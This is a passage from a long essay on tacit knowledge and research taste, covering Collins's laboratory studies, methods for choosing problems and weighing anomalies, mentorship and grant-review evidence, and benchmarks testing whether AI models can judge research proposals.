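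Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, report that people well socialised in a group's language were indistinguishable in such tests from people who also shared its practices. Collins and Evans also conjecture that talk alone could in principle make anyone fully fluent, though they call this idea bold and say it may be wrong. Ribeiro and Lima disagree, arguing that all deep understanding rests on practice. In reply, Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, cite Madeleine, a severely disabled woman who, according to the neurologist Oliver Sacks, spoke fluently about a world in which she could do very little. They ask where her understanding of other people's lives came from, if not from conversation. But they admit that Sacks wrote about her for a different purpose and is not a reliable source on this point.

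Whichever side is right, the tests measured understanding through answers to questions. Collins and Evans say that conversation can teach people to understand a practice but not to do it. Collins found this out when he tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself. He ended up in another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans later called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. Systems that learn from text could likewise come to discuss research like an expert without being able to do it. They are also at a slight disadvantage to Collins, who learned by talking to physicists who could correct him.

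### Whether anyone could write it down

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that most of what people call tacit knowledge is merely uncodified, meaning that someone could write it down if the benefit justified the cost. On this view, the Glasgow group needed a better manual, and its trips to Moscow are evidence more about incentives than about the limits of language.

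Much in the two cases supports them. The thread lengths, the pumping times and the trick with the ear can all be described in a few sentences. Collins himself says that skills become routine when scientists come to understand which details matter and make them explicit, or when someone packages the whole procedure in a machine. Two Canadian firms were already manufacturing TEA lasers when he wrote his first study.

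But some of the Russian knowledge was already in print. Readers of the book could have learned about the pork fat and seen the short thread, yet they had the same trouble as Ryle's chess player with his maxims. They could not tell that these details, out of all those in the book, decided whether the experiment worked. A longer manual would have given them more details to sort through.

A later article about the TEA laser provided a better test. It included scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group trying to build a laser from it first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, the group decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would turn out.

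The economists are probably right about most apparatus in the long run. At first, though, even the people who can do a new experiment do not know what they ought to write down, and that is when other laboratories most want to learn it. Filming the work might help more than a manual. A film of Checkhov's week in Glasgow would have captured the short thread whether or not anyone thought it important, although a viewer would still have had to notice it.

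### Whether people share one thing

Stephen Turner raises a different objection in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994). He doubts that members of a group share a single hidden thing, whether a practice or a body of tacit knowledge, that passes from one person to the next, though sociologists often write as if they do. A learner sees only what other people do and how they respond to her, and she develops her own habits from this. Two people can perform equally well with quite different habits, so similar performance doesn't prove that they share the same tacit knowledge.

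The laboratory studies tend to support him. One group of laser builders filed its electrodes to shape and another used banister rail. The Glasgow group hung its sapphire on silk thread for most runs. An Australian group, which briefly reported high values of its own, used tungsten wire and apparently had no Russian help. All these groups could get the result without necessarily having the same knowledge.

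Collins's claim about collective tacit knowledge is more vulnerable to Turner's objection than his laboratory studies are. In a review of *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Taber (2013) writes that Collins sees individuals as parasites that feed on knowledge located in society. Turner doubts that this kind of shared knowledge exists.

One of Collins's mistakes in the 2015 test suggests a reply to Turner. One question was why anyone would build a detector underground. Collins was thinking of the changing gravitational pull of the air as the weather changes, which had been the right answer about ten years earlier. Physicists had since come to think that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem. Collins was wrong because the field had changed its view and he had not kept up, so at least the standard for a right answer did not depend on what was in his own head. Turner could answer that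 many individual physicists had read the same results and changed their minds.

The practical finding holds either way, since visits helped the Glasgow group whatever passed between them and Checkhov. But a learner who studies the choices of fifty good researchers should not assume that they all share one skill. They may have fifty different sets of habits, some of which would not work well together.

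### From apparatus to judgment

Choosing a research problem is a very different skill from greasing a thread. Collins meant his argument to cover theoretical science as well, but he conceded that the TEA laser was probably "untypically suitable" for making it. The laser was so new that its builders could not have learned the tricks as students, and much of their skill was visible in the apparatus.

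The sapphire study involves something closer to research judgment. Checkhov's patience reflected a judgment about when to believe a low reading and when to keep trying, and his use of a poor vacuum reflected a judgment about which runs justified the effort of a good one. The microbiologist with the sixth flask faced both kinds of decision. The Glasgow group learned Checkhov's approach by working beside him, so at least some judgment can pass between people in the same way as manual skill.

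Collins's own loss of expertise is further evidence of this. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber, whose earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost credibility, published a paper linking the waves to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked scientists in the field about it and found that nobody else had read it. They had ignored it because of Weber's reputation, although to an outsider it looked like a major discovery. The paper still passed the automatic screening of a large preprint server in 2015.

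Collins calls this ability domain-specific discrimination, and it was the loss he felt most when he spent less time with the physicists. He could repair gaps in his technical knowledge with a few emails or a telephone call, but getting to know the strengths and biases of a community took years. In two days of emails about the first detected gravitational wave, he found 45 senders and roughly knew only 20 of them. He thought he would have known around 40 a few years earlier. This is one man's report on himself, but it suggests that contact matters at least as much for this sort of judgment as for working with apparatus.

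Judgment is harder to check, however. A TEA laser either works or it doesn't, so both teacher and pupil find out whether the lesson succeeded. When scientists dispute whether an effect exists, an experiment may not settle whose technique was sound. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. Pinch (2013) sees a tension between this idea, which treats the right result as something scientists have to agree on, and the studies of tacit knowledge, which assume there is a real skill to acquire. That assumption seems safe enough for the laser and the sapphire, but less so for a supervisor's sense of which problems are promising, because her students may copy it for years before anyone finds out whether it was any good.

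## Choosing a problem

The microbiologist chose the resistant strain over the drought catalogue and the soil community before she had run a single experiment. Her choice depended on how much each answer would matter, how likely she was to get it, how long the work would take, and how well the problem suited her. She could combine the first three into a rough figure for what a year of work should bring:

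expected value per year = value of an answer × chance of getting it ÷ years of work

Suppose she scores the value of each answer in points. The size of a point is arbitrary, so only the ratios between scores matter.

| Problem | Value of an answer | Chance of success | Years of work | Expected value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought catalogue | 10 | 95% | 1 | 9.5 |
| Resistant strain | 60 | 40% | 2 | 12 |
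| Soil community | 400 | 10% | 5 | 8 |

Based on these invented figures, she should study the strain. Fit has no separate column because it affects the values in the others. A colleague trained in mathematical modelling might have a 25% chance of success with the soil community. That problem would then be worth 20 points a year to him and could be his best choice, although it ranks last of the three for her.

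A researcher's past projects give her some basis for estimating how many years a new one will take, if she remembers the delays. To estimate the chance of success, she would need to know how often similar attempts had failed, and most failures go unpublished. The value of the answer is the hardest to estimate, and she could misjudge it by a factor of ten without ever finding out. It depends on what other people later do with the answer and on what they would have done without her. If a rival laboratory is a year away from the same result, her success only brings the answer forward by a year.

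Small errors can change the ranking. If the strain takes three years instead of two, it falls to 8 points a year and ties for last place. If its chance of success is 30%, it falls to 9 and the catalogue ranks first. If the soil community has a 20% chance, it rises to 16 and ranks first. If each of the three inputs for the strain could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, its true value could be anywhere from 1.5 to 96 points a year, while the best and worst options in the table differ only by a factor of 1.5. She should also expect the problem she picks to be worth less than she estimated, because picking the highest figure favours problems whose value she has overestimated.

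The table also assumes that a failed project takes as long as a successful one. If she can find out early that a project will fail, the formula becomes:

expected value per year = value × chance of success ÷ (chance of success × years to succeed + chance of failure × years until she stops)

Suppose a six-month pilot study would tell her for certain whether the soil model can work. Nine times in ten she would lose only half a year, so the average attempt would take 0.95 years and the expected value would rise from 8 points a year to about 42. The soil project would move from last to first in the ranking, although it would be no more likely to succeed. She would need knowledge of the science, rather than arithmetic, to think of such a pilot.

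### What written advice leaves open

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, gave some of the best-known advice on choosing problems in a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*. He used to ask the chemists he ate lunch with what the important problems in their field were, and later why they were not working on them. For him, a problem's importance depended partly on whether anyone had a reasonable way to attack it, so he did not count time travel as important, despite its enormous consequences. He said that great scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind while they look for ways to attack them, and drop everything else when they find one.

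Following Hamming's advice, the microbiologist would avoid both the catalogue, because it hardly matters, and the soil community, if she really has no way to study it. But the advice does not help her judge whether an attack is reasonable. She might think that she cannot study the soil community when other people already know a method that would make it feasible.

The biologist Uri Alon, in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), suggested plotting problems on a chart with feasibility on one axis and interest on the other. A researcher can then discard any problem that is both harder and less interesting than another. The three problems in the table all survive this test because the more interesting ones are also harder. Alon also advised researchers to consider their career stage, with easier problems for beginners, to take months before committing, and to listen to an inner voice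 about what is interesting. This is sensible, but following that inner voice requires the judgment the advice was supposed to teach.

In *Problem choice and decision trees in science and engineering* (2024), Michael Fischbach and Christopher Walsh complained that researchers often choose a problem in days and then spend years on it. They recommended listing the assumptions on which a project depends, estimating the risk of each, and testing the risky ones early. Such a list might well lead the microbiologist to the pilot study, but it will not give her reliable odds of success. Few people can tell an assumption with a 63% chance of being true from one with a 72% chance. Yet if the soil model depends on five independent assumptions, the project has about a 10% chance of success at 63% each and about a 19% chance at 72% each.

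W. I. B. Beveridge, a Cambridge professor of animal pathology, wrote more directly about judgment in *The Art of Scientific Investigation*. In a passage that Popova reproduces in *On Scientific Taste*, he described scientific taste as a feeling that a line of work is worth following, "perhaps without knowing why". Someone with this taste looks further ahead than others, and may see only vague hints that the work leads towards one of several crucial questions. He compared the feeling to the way a practised writer senses that a sentence is correct without analysing its grammar.

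Beveridge wrote that a researcher's feeling that a problem is worth pursuing may or may not be reliable, and that only results can tell. This kind of taste is therefore harder to learn than grammar, since a researcher may choose only ten major problems in a career and so has few results to learn from. Beveridge also thought that people could cultivate taste by reading how discoveries were made, though such accounts usually leave out the problems that the discoverers rejected.

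*Two rules for good research taste*, by the machine-learning researcher agarriga, is a more recent attempt to write taste down. He calls taste tacit knowledge that only direct experience can properly transmit, but he still offers rules. One is to distrust a research direction that needs a lot of mathematics and has "promise" instead of impressive results. He learned this by spending years on Bayesian machine learning, which treats a model's parameters as uncertain quantities, before concluding that it would never work well for his purposes. He was angry afterwards because he assumed the experienced people around him had known this and had not told him.

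If he is right about them, his lesson was relational tacit knowledge, and one frank conversation might have saved him several years. But the rule is hard to apply because it gives no way to recognize exceptions. agarriga concedes that one of the theories he would have dismissed, about infinitely wide neural networks, led to a useful method for training real ones. A beginner who followed his rule strictly would have missed it.

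### Learning from a master

Even if written advice doesn't convey the judgment itself, students may still learn it by working with someone who has it. For *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. Of the 92 laureates she studied who had done their prize-winning work in the country, 48 had worked under another laureate as students or junior colleagues. Her interviewees said that the facts and techniques they had acquired mattered less than learning how a mentor thought, what standard of work he would accept, and what he considered an important problem.

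These interviews are the most direct testimony available on what apprentices learn from masters, but like the 50 published papers in the surprise example, they cover only successes. Students who had the same masters but won no prize might have described their training in the same way. The laureates were also recalling events from decades earlier, and people may like to say that they learned a way of thinking from a famous teacher.

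Another objection is that the figure of 48 out of 92 may reflect selection rather than teaching. Zuckerman recognised that ambitious students looked for the best laboratories and that masters took the students who impressed them most. A master who recruited well could therefore produce several laureates without teaching them anything.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate teaching from selection with much more data. They followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.17 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They used doctoral thesis records and online academic family trees to identify who had supervised whom.

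Ma and colleagues could not assign students to supervisors at random, so they compared supervisors with similar records. For each scientist who would later win a prize, they found others who matched on 11 attributes, including field, publications, citations, number of students and university rank. They matched the supervisors year by year from the start of their careers until the year of the prize. They reasoned that supervisors with equal records would attract equally able students. Unlike their matches, the future prizewinners had an ability that their records did not yet show, and any later difference between the two groups of students might come from exposure to it. Among the future prizewinners' students, they counted only those who had graduated before the prize, so that the supervisor's fame could not have attracted them.

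In the raw data, those protégés were 5.2 times as likely as other supervisors' protégés to win a scientific prize, and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. The ratios were about the same for protégés who had graduated at least ten years before the supervisor's prize. After matching and further statistical controls, the ratios fell to 2.1 for prizes and 1.4 for the academy. Much of the raw advantage is therefore associated with other differences between the two groups, but a sizeable gap remains.

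Ma and colleagues also checked whether the students had started out equal. The two groups found first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and IQ scores for a sample of them did not differ significantly. In the first ten years after graduation, the protégés of future prizewinners averaged 28 citations a year against 37 for the others, but they then overtook them. If the future prizewinners had simply recruited the most obviously brilliant students, those students would probably have been ahead early on.

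But the students may have differed in a way these checks could not detect. Suppose two professors have equal citation counts, but one has better ideas about what to work on next. A student who notices this during a visit will prefer that professor, but she must already have some research taste to notice it. Hiring committees might miss her taste, just as citation counts don't reflect the professor's. Her slow start and later success could mean that she learned to choose difficult problems, or that she had always been drawn to them.

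The supervisor may also help in ways other than teaching. Members of the National Academy of Sciences elect new members, and in the regression for academy election, having a supervisor in the academy multiplied a protégé's odds by about 2.1, compared with 1.4 for having a supervisor who later won a prize. Good training could explain part of that, but so could nominations and introductions. Prizes depend on nominations too. The regression also holds constant the protégé's own citations and number of coauthors, which a good supervisor might have increased, so it could miss some of the effect of teaching. The ratio of 2.1 could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of that effect.

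The result most relevant to imitation is that protégés did better when they studied different topics from their supervisors and wrote a smaller share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues suggest that supervisors pass on a general skill, such as selecting and framing problems, which protégés can use elsewhere. In Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, Uzzi says mentees must take the tacit knowledge and break new ground with it. The finding about shared papers is less impressive than it sounds, because a scientist with a long and successful career writes many papers after leaving her supervisor, so the shared ones become a small fraction. The finding about topics is less affected by this problem.

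Supervisors may not favour the independence associated with success. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study of 62 highly productive mentors, who overwhelmingly named people with careers essentially identical to their own as their most successful protégés. A learner who tried to please such a mentor would copy his topics. She might do better to work out why he chose them and use the same reasons to choose different topics, but that is much harder to learn by watching.

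Apprentices probably learn something about choosing problems, since the laureates' testimony and the matched comparison both suggest this and have different weaknesses. How much they learn is unknown. A department could find out by assigning willing students to supervisors at random, but Ma and colleagues rule this out because it could harm the students' careers.

### Whether reviewers can pick the better proposal

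Apprentices can learn to recognise promising problems only from experts who can recognise them. Grant review offers a large-scale test of whether experts can, since panels of scientists score proposals before the work begins and researchers can later compare those scores with what the funded projects produced.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha, in *Big names or big ideas* (2015), followed more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants whose review scores were one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The relationship persisted when Li and Agha controlled for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage. The reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not show, and were not simply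 rewarding famous applicants who would have done well anyway.

Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall replied in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They reanalysed the same data for the 102,740 grants that the panels had placed in the top 20%, and found that the scores poorly predicted which of these projects would be productive. They chose this range because funding had become scarce, with success rates often around 10%, so panels now mostly had to choose among very good proposals.

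These results are compatible because a panel can tell good proposals from mediocre ones on average and still do little better than guess when it has to rank two good ones. The microbiologist's choice is like ranking two good proposals, because she had already discarded the hopeless problems.

Neither analysis could measure the outcomes of rejected proposals, most of which were not funded. Both also measured success largely by citations and publications, so they tested whether one group of scientists could predict what other scientists would later use and cite. A panel that overlooked the same ideas as the rest of its field would still do well on that test.

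### Can a model predict what experts prefer?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, tests whether language models can judge research proposals. Models had to predict which of two proposals for AI safety research (research on preventing harm from AI systems) an experienced researcher would prefer.

The study started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme. The model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them. After some filtering and additions by hand, there were 45 questions, and the model wrote three new proposals for each. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged these 135 proposals, with four researchers assigned to each. Each researcher gave an overall score from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. The researchers then discussed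 their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This took about ten minutes per proposal.

Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question they preferred 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement across all the revised preferences was 49%. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences in which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion. Baig and colleagues measured this by comparing those preferences with those of the pair of researchers who had not taken part in that discussion, so the 68% does not merely reflect people persuading each other.

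The final test used only pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The number of pairs per proposal was also capped, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs, built from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with the first researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. That estimate often combined scores from two different people, because many pairs contained proposals from different questions and no second researcher had scored both. In the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible, agreement was 83%.

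The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. With more time to reason, its score rose from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the other 18, where both answered the same question. A score that far below half suggests that the model was applying the wrong standard. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, even though the instructions told them not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage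 points. Some of the gap between models and people therefore comes from a habit of following instructions too closely and may have little to do with research taste.

The figure of 77% is not the highest possible score either. Suppose the researchers share a standard, each judges a pair by it correctly with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

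chance of agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 77% gives a *p* of about 87%. A model that applied the shared standard perfectly would also score about 87%, because the remaining labels are researchers' slips. A model that scores 60% applies the standard correctly about 64% of the time. The comparison with people also puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers discussed each batch for an hour before labelling it, while the models had to judge without discussion.

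A more basic limit is that nobody carried out the 135 projects. If the researchers share a mistaken belief about which techniques will work, a model that reproduces the mistake will score higher than one that avoids it. Agreement can show that there is a common standard and that a model has learned some of it. Such a model could be a useful substitute for a colleague's first opinion of a draft, as Baig and colleagues hope, but nobody would yet know how good the colleague's opinion was.

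The recorded discussions suggest what a better test would need. The text of the proposal caused 28% of the disagreements, because one researcher had misread it, both found it confusing, or it was unclear how far it had to answer the question. Another 9% arose because someone did not know about earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In the microbiologist's table, the factual disagreements are about the chance of success, and the disagreements over weight are about how to add up the columns. Running the projects could settle many of the factual disagreements, but not how much weight to give novelty.

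### Better designs for weaker questions

SnyderBench, a test from November 2026, scored the choice of question separately from the plan for answering it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared proposals by language models with the published work of James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former adviser.

Nineteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model then tried 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, which produced more than 260 usable proposals. Doctoral candidates in American politics and AI graders compared pairs of one model's proposal and one condensed paper by Snyder, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach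 more about something important if the answers were not already known.

The early models did badly on design. GPT-4 beat Snyder only 9% of the time, and early models often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not. Such states differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of the policy's effect. From January 2026, almost all the new models beat him more often than not. They had begun to look for natural experiments, in which some accident exposes one group to a policy but not a similar group. The graders still mostly preferred Snyder on the importance of the question.

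The result on design needs some qualification because Snyder published many of the papers decades ago, when standards for this kind of study were lower. He also had to find real data and carry out the analysis, while a model only has to describe a study that would be convincing if it worked. Even so, the improvement within a few years is striking, and it agrees with a test in another field. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed problem in AI development and measured how efficiently they chose experiments. The best model reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half as much computing for its experiments. In both tests, models did well when someone else had supplied the problem or when graders judged only the plan.

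The result on questions is harder to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that models may not yet have learned what makes a political question important, or that there may be little to learn because the quality of a question in their field is not a stable property. They also wonder whether people value a question partly because a human asked it. The grading was blind, so this is unlikely to have directly affected the scores, unless the graders could guess which proposals came from a machine.

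Graders can prefer Snyder's questions overall even if they don't agree with one another about individual pairs. Suppose two graders each favour Snyder in 70% of pairs, but the pairs where they favour the model are unrelated. They will agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), the rate expected by chance given their shared preference for Snyder. In that case, they agree that his questions are better as a group, perhaps because they are less predictable or closer to what the field already discusses, but not on which of the models' questions are good. Training a model on their individual verdicts would then teach it little more than to sound like Snyder.

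Asking the same graders to judge the same pairs again a month later would help to tell the explanations apart. If they contradicted their earlier answers, the verdicts would be mostly noise. If each grader stayed consistent but still disagreed with the others, they would have stable but different tastes, like the laboratories that built the same laser with different habits. A model could then learn to choose questions as one researcher does, but it would need many of that person's choices, and averaging over all the graders would hide the differences between them.

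## Telling an important anomaly from an error

Some of a researcher's results will contradict what she expected, and she has to decide how seriously to take each one. The instrument or procedure may be at fault, or the result may be due to chance. An auxiliary assumption, something she took for granted in making the prediction apart from the idea she was testing, may be wrong. Or she may have found an unknown effect. She can ignore the result, repeat the experiment unchanged, vary it to test which explanation is right, or start a new line of work.

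The culture in the microbiologist's sixth flask could have survived for several reasons. Another microbe might have contaminated it, or she might have forgotten to add the drug. A chance mutation might have made some cells resistant. She had assumed that her usual dose kills any culture, but it might be too weak for a very crowded one, where each cell gets less of the drug. Or the cells might protect one another.

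### One flask, worked through

Suppose she could look back on 1,000 sets of six flasks, where each set had one crowded flask and one unexpected survivor. The first column of numbers below gives her guess at the causes.

| Explanation | All unexpected survivors | Survivor was the crowded flask | Fresh cells then live | Fresh cells then die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 800 | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| Chance mutation | 120 | 60 | 3 | 57 |
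| Dose too weak for a crowd | 50 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Unknown protective effect | 30 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 | 45 | 295 |

The second column gives her estimate, under each explanation, of the chance that the affected flask would be the crowded one. A fault could affect any flask, but one left standing over a weekend is somewhat more exposed, so she puts the chance at 25%. Mutants are more likely where there are more cells, so she puts it at 50%. The last two explanations require crowding, so the chance is 100%.

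The last two columns show her one-day test of the filtered fluid on fresh cells. Filtering removes contaminants and mutants, so under the first two explanations the fresh cells should nearly always die. She allows a 5% chance that they live, in case the contaminant or mutant leaked something protective. She puts that chance at 10% if the dose was too weak and 90% if the cells release a protective substance.

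The protective effect starts at 3% (30 of 1,000) and rises to about 9% because the survivor was crowded (30 of 340). It reaches 60% if the fresh cells live (27 of 45) and drops to 1% if they die. This is Bayes' theorem again, in a form that suits several rival explanations:

probability after the result = probability before × chance of the result if the explanation is true ÷ overall chance of the result

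Suppose that purifying the substance would take 80 working days, and that establishing a real effect is worth 300 days of work to her. If the chance that the effect is real is 9%, she would spend 80 days for an average return of 26, so she should ignore the flask. If the chance is 60%, the average return is 180 days, so she should purify the substance. The test has a 13% chance of changing her decision, and when it does she gains 100 days on average. The test is therefore worth about 13 days to her and takes one day.

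Repeating the experiment would help less. Suppose a fault or mutation has a 10% chance of recurring in a new crowded flask, and each of the other two explanations has a 90% chance. The flask would survive again in 98 of the 340 cases, and the protective effect would account for only 27 of those, or 28%. The weak dose would be the leading explanation, accounting for 45, and further repeats could never distinguish it from the protective effect because survival is equally likely under both.

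The conclusion depends heavily on the first column. If protective effects were ten times rarer, a successful fluid test would raise the probability to only about 13%, and she would need another control before committing four months. Part of an experienced researcher's skill may be having roughly the right figures for this column without being able to state them. A beginner who overrates her own technique will spend time following up results that are errors. The table also can't account for explanations the researcher hasn't thought of.

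### What biologists do with surprises

In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States. He recorded their weekly meetings because scientists often could not remember afterwards how an idea had developed. The meetings gave him a fuller record than interviews, laboratory books or papers.

In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Stein, Dunbar and colleagues analysed 12 meetings from three such laboratories. The meetings covered 28 projects and 165 experiments, which had produced 417 results. Of these, 223 (53%) contradicted the scientists' predictions. To follow up every surprising result, these scientists would therefore have had to pursue more than half of their results.

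For 196 of the 223 surprises, the scientists first blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature. They offered a theoretical explanation for only 27 (12%). In interviews after the meetings, they mostly justified this caution by saying how often methods go wrong, which is the reasoning behind the first column of the microbiologist's table. They still followed up 154 of the surprises, using the same method, a modified one, or similar control conditions in other experiments, and 84 recurred. For those 84, they offered 51 theoretical explanations (61%) and 33 methodological ones.

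Recurrence, then, made the scientists take a surprise seriously. It rules out a one-off slip, but an incubator set to the wrong temperature gives the same wrong result every time, which may be why they still blamed the method in 33 cases. The 51 surprises they explained theoretically were 23% of the total, about twice the share they had explained that way at first. Either they were too sceptical at first or they were too generous later. The study can't show which, because it did not track whether the explanations held up. It also doesn't show how many of the 69 surprises that nobody followed up were real.

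Before studying an immunology laboratory, Baker (1994) noted in *How Scientists Reason* that many experiments had found that people ignore evidence against their hypotheses, while other research had found that they focus on it. Fugelsang and colleagues suggest that the amount of evidence matters. They gave 32 students a theory about whether a red pill causes happiness, then showed them results from 40 patients. The students gave strong results less weight when the theory made those results implausible, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once they had seen all 40 results. With so few students, the effect may have remained but been too small to detect.

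### Four persistent anomalies

Some errors recur as faithfully as real effects. Four famous anomalies all survived repetition, and two of them were mistakes.

In 1821 the astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables for the orbit of Uranus. William Herschel had discovered the planet in 1781, but earlier astronomers had recorded it as a star, and Bouvard could not find one orbit that fit both the old and the new observations. He blamed the old observers and left out their data. Uranus soon drifted from the new tables, and by the mid-1840s it was about two arcminutes off, far more than the usual observing errors. Several observatories saw the same drift, so one faulty telescope could not explain it. But nobody knew whether Newton's law of gravity failed at that distance or an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where such a planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann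 Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position.

Predictions of Uranus's orbit were wrong because of an auxiliary assumption, that astronomers already knew all the large planets. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain a drift in Mercury's orbit, but there was no such planet, and Einstein's new theory of gravity accounted for the drift in 1915. An astronomer in 1845 had good reason to pursue the anomaly in Uranus's orbit, but could not have known whether a new planet or a new theory of gravity would explain it.

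Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Labs had a similar puzzle in 1964, when they measured radio noise with a large horn-shaped antenna. Engineers express such noise as a temperature. After allowing for the atmosphere and the antenna itself, Penzias and Wilson had about 3.5 degrees left over, give or take one degree. Their colleague E. A. Ohm had found a surplus of about 3.3 degrees in 1961, but his margin of error was about as large, so he had little reason to pursue it. Penzias and Wilson had a more accurate reference, cooled with liquid helium. They pointed the antenna at New York City, taped over its joints, and cleared out pigeons and their droppings. The noise hardly changed, and was the same in every direction and season. They still had no explanation when they learned, in 1965, that physicists at Princeton were looking for faint radiation left over from a hot early universe.

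In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in Italy and arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. With some 16,000 detections, chance was a very poor explanation. But relativity had passed a century of tests, and in 1987 neutrinos from a star that exploded about 168,000 light years away had reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light, although they had much less energy than OPERA's neutrinos.

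The OPERA team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses and got the same result. This ruled out a mistake about when the neutrinos had set off, but both runs relied on the same timing equipment. Early in 2012 the physicists found a badly connected optical fibre that had delayed a timing signal, and a clock that ran slightly fast. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory with its own timing, found no neutrinos travelling faster than light. The OPERA physicists were right to investigate and to ask others for help, but nobody had good reason to believe the result. Someone who gave faster-than-light neutrinos one chance in a million, and an undetected timing fault one in a hundred, should have favoured the fault by 10,000 to one, and recording more early neutrinos would not have changed those odds.

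René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, announced N-rays in 1903, when X-rays and radioactivity had been known for less than ten years and another new radiation was quite believable. The evidence was a slight brightening of a faint spark or glowing screen, which observers judged by eye in a dark room. Dozens of French scientists saw it, but several prominent physicists elsewhere did not. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot, who was using an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, but the reported spectrum stayed the same.

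A real effect should persist when researchers change things that shouldn't matter, and stop when they remove its supposed cause. The noise at Bell Labs persisted through such changes. Observers still reported seeing N-rays after the supposed cause had been removed. When OPERA repeated its measurement, it changed the pulses but not the clocks, so the repeat could not expose the timing fault.

### The experimenter's regress

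Wood's trick worked because everyone agreed on what the prism was supposed to do. With a new effect, scientists may not agree on what a working instrument should show. This leads to a circular problem that Collins calls the experimenter's regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, but to know whether a detector is good, they need to know whether it gives the right result, which depends on whether the waves are there.

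Physicists faced this problem around 1970, when Joe Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with aluminium bars and other groups built detectors that found nothing. Weber's supporters and critics could each blame the other side's detectors. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that the experiments alone could not settle the dispute, and that physicists settled it partly through persuasion and judgments of reputation.

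Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that the critics had good experimental reasons. They calibrated their detectors with pulses of known energy, and their method of analysis picked up these pulses better than Weber's did. They also tried Weber's analysis on their own data and found nothing. Weber had reported matching signals in his own and another group's data, but he had misread the clock times, and the supposed matches were hours apart. All these checks could be made without knowing whether gravitational waves existed.

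Collins answered that a calibration pulse is only a substitute for the real signal, so Weber could say that real waves had a different shape. This was logically possible, but he needed a new excuse for each independent check, and all of them had to be true. If three unrelated methods each have a 20% chance of missing a real effect, the chance that all three miss it is under 1%. The calculation fails if the methods share a weak point, as OPERA's two runs did. The regress is most serious when only one kind of instrument can detect an effect and nobody can imitate the signal. The physicists who measured sapphire were luckier, because a flaw in the set-up could hardly have produced a high reading.

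### How AI agents treat unexpected results

An AI agent, a language model that works through a task by running code and other tools, faces a similar problem when its data contradict what it learned in training. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) created such contradictions by editing the data files for 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. Some edits were harmless, some removed the evidence for the correct answer, and others reversed it, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm what each edited file supported.

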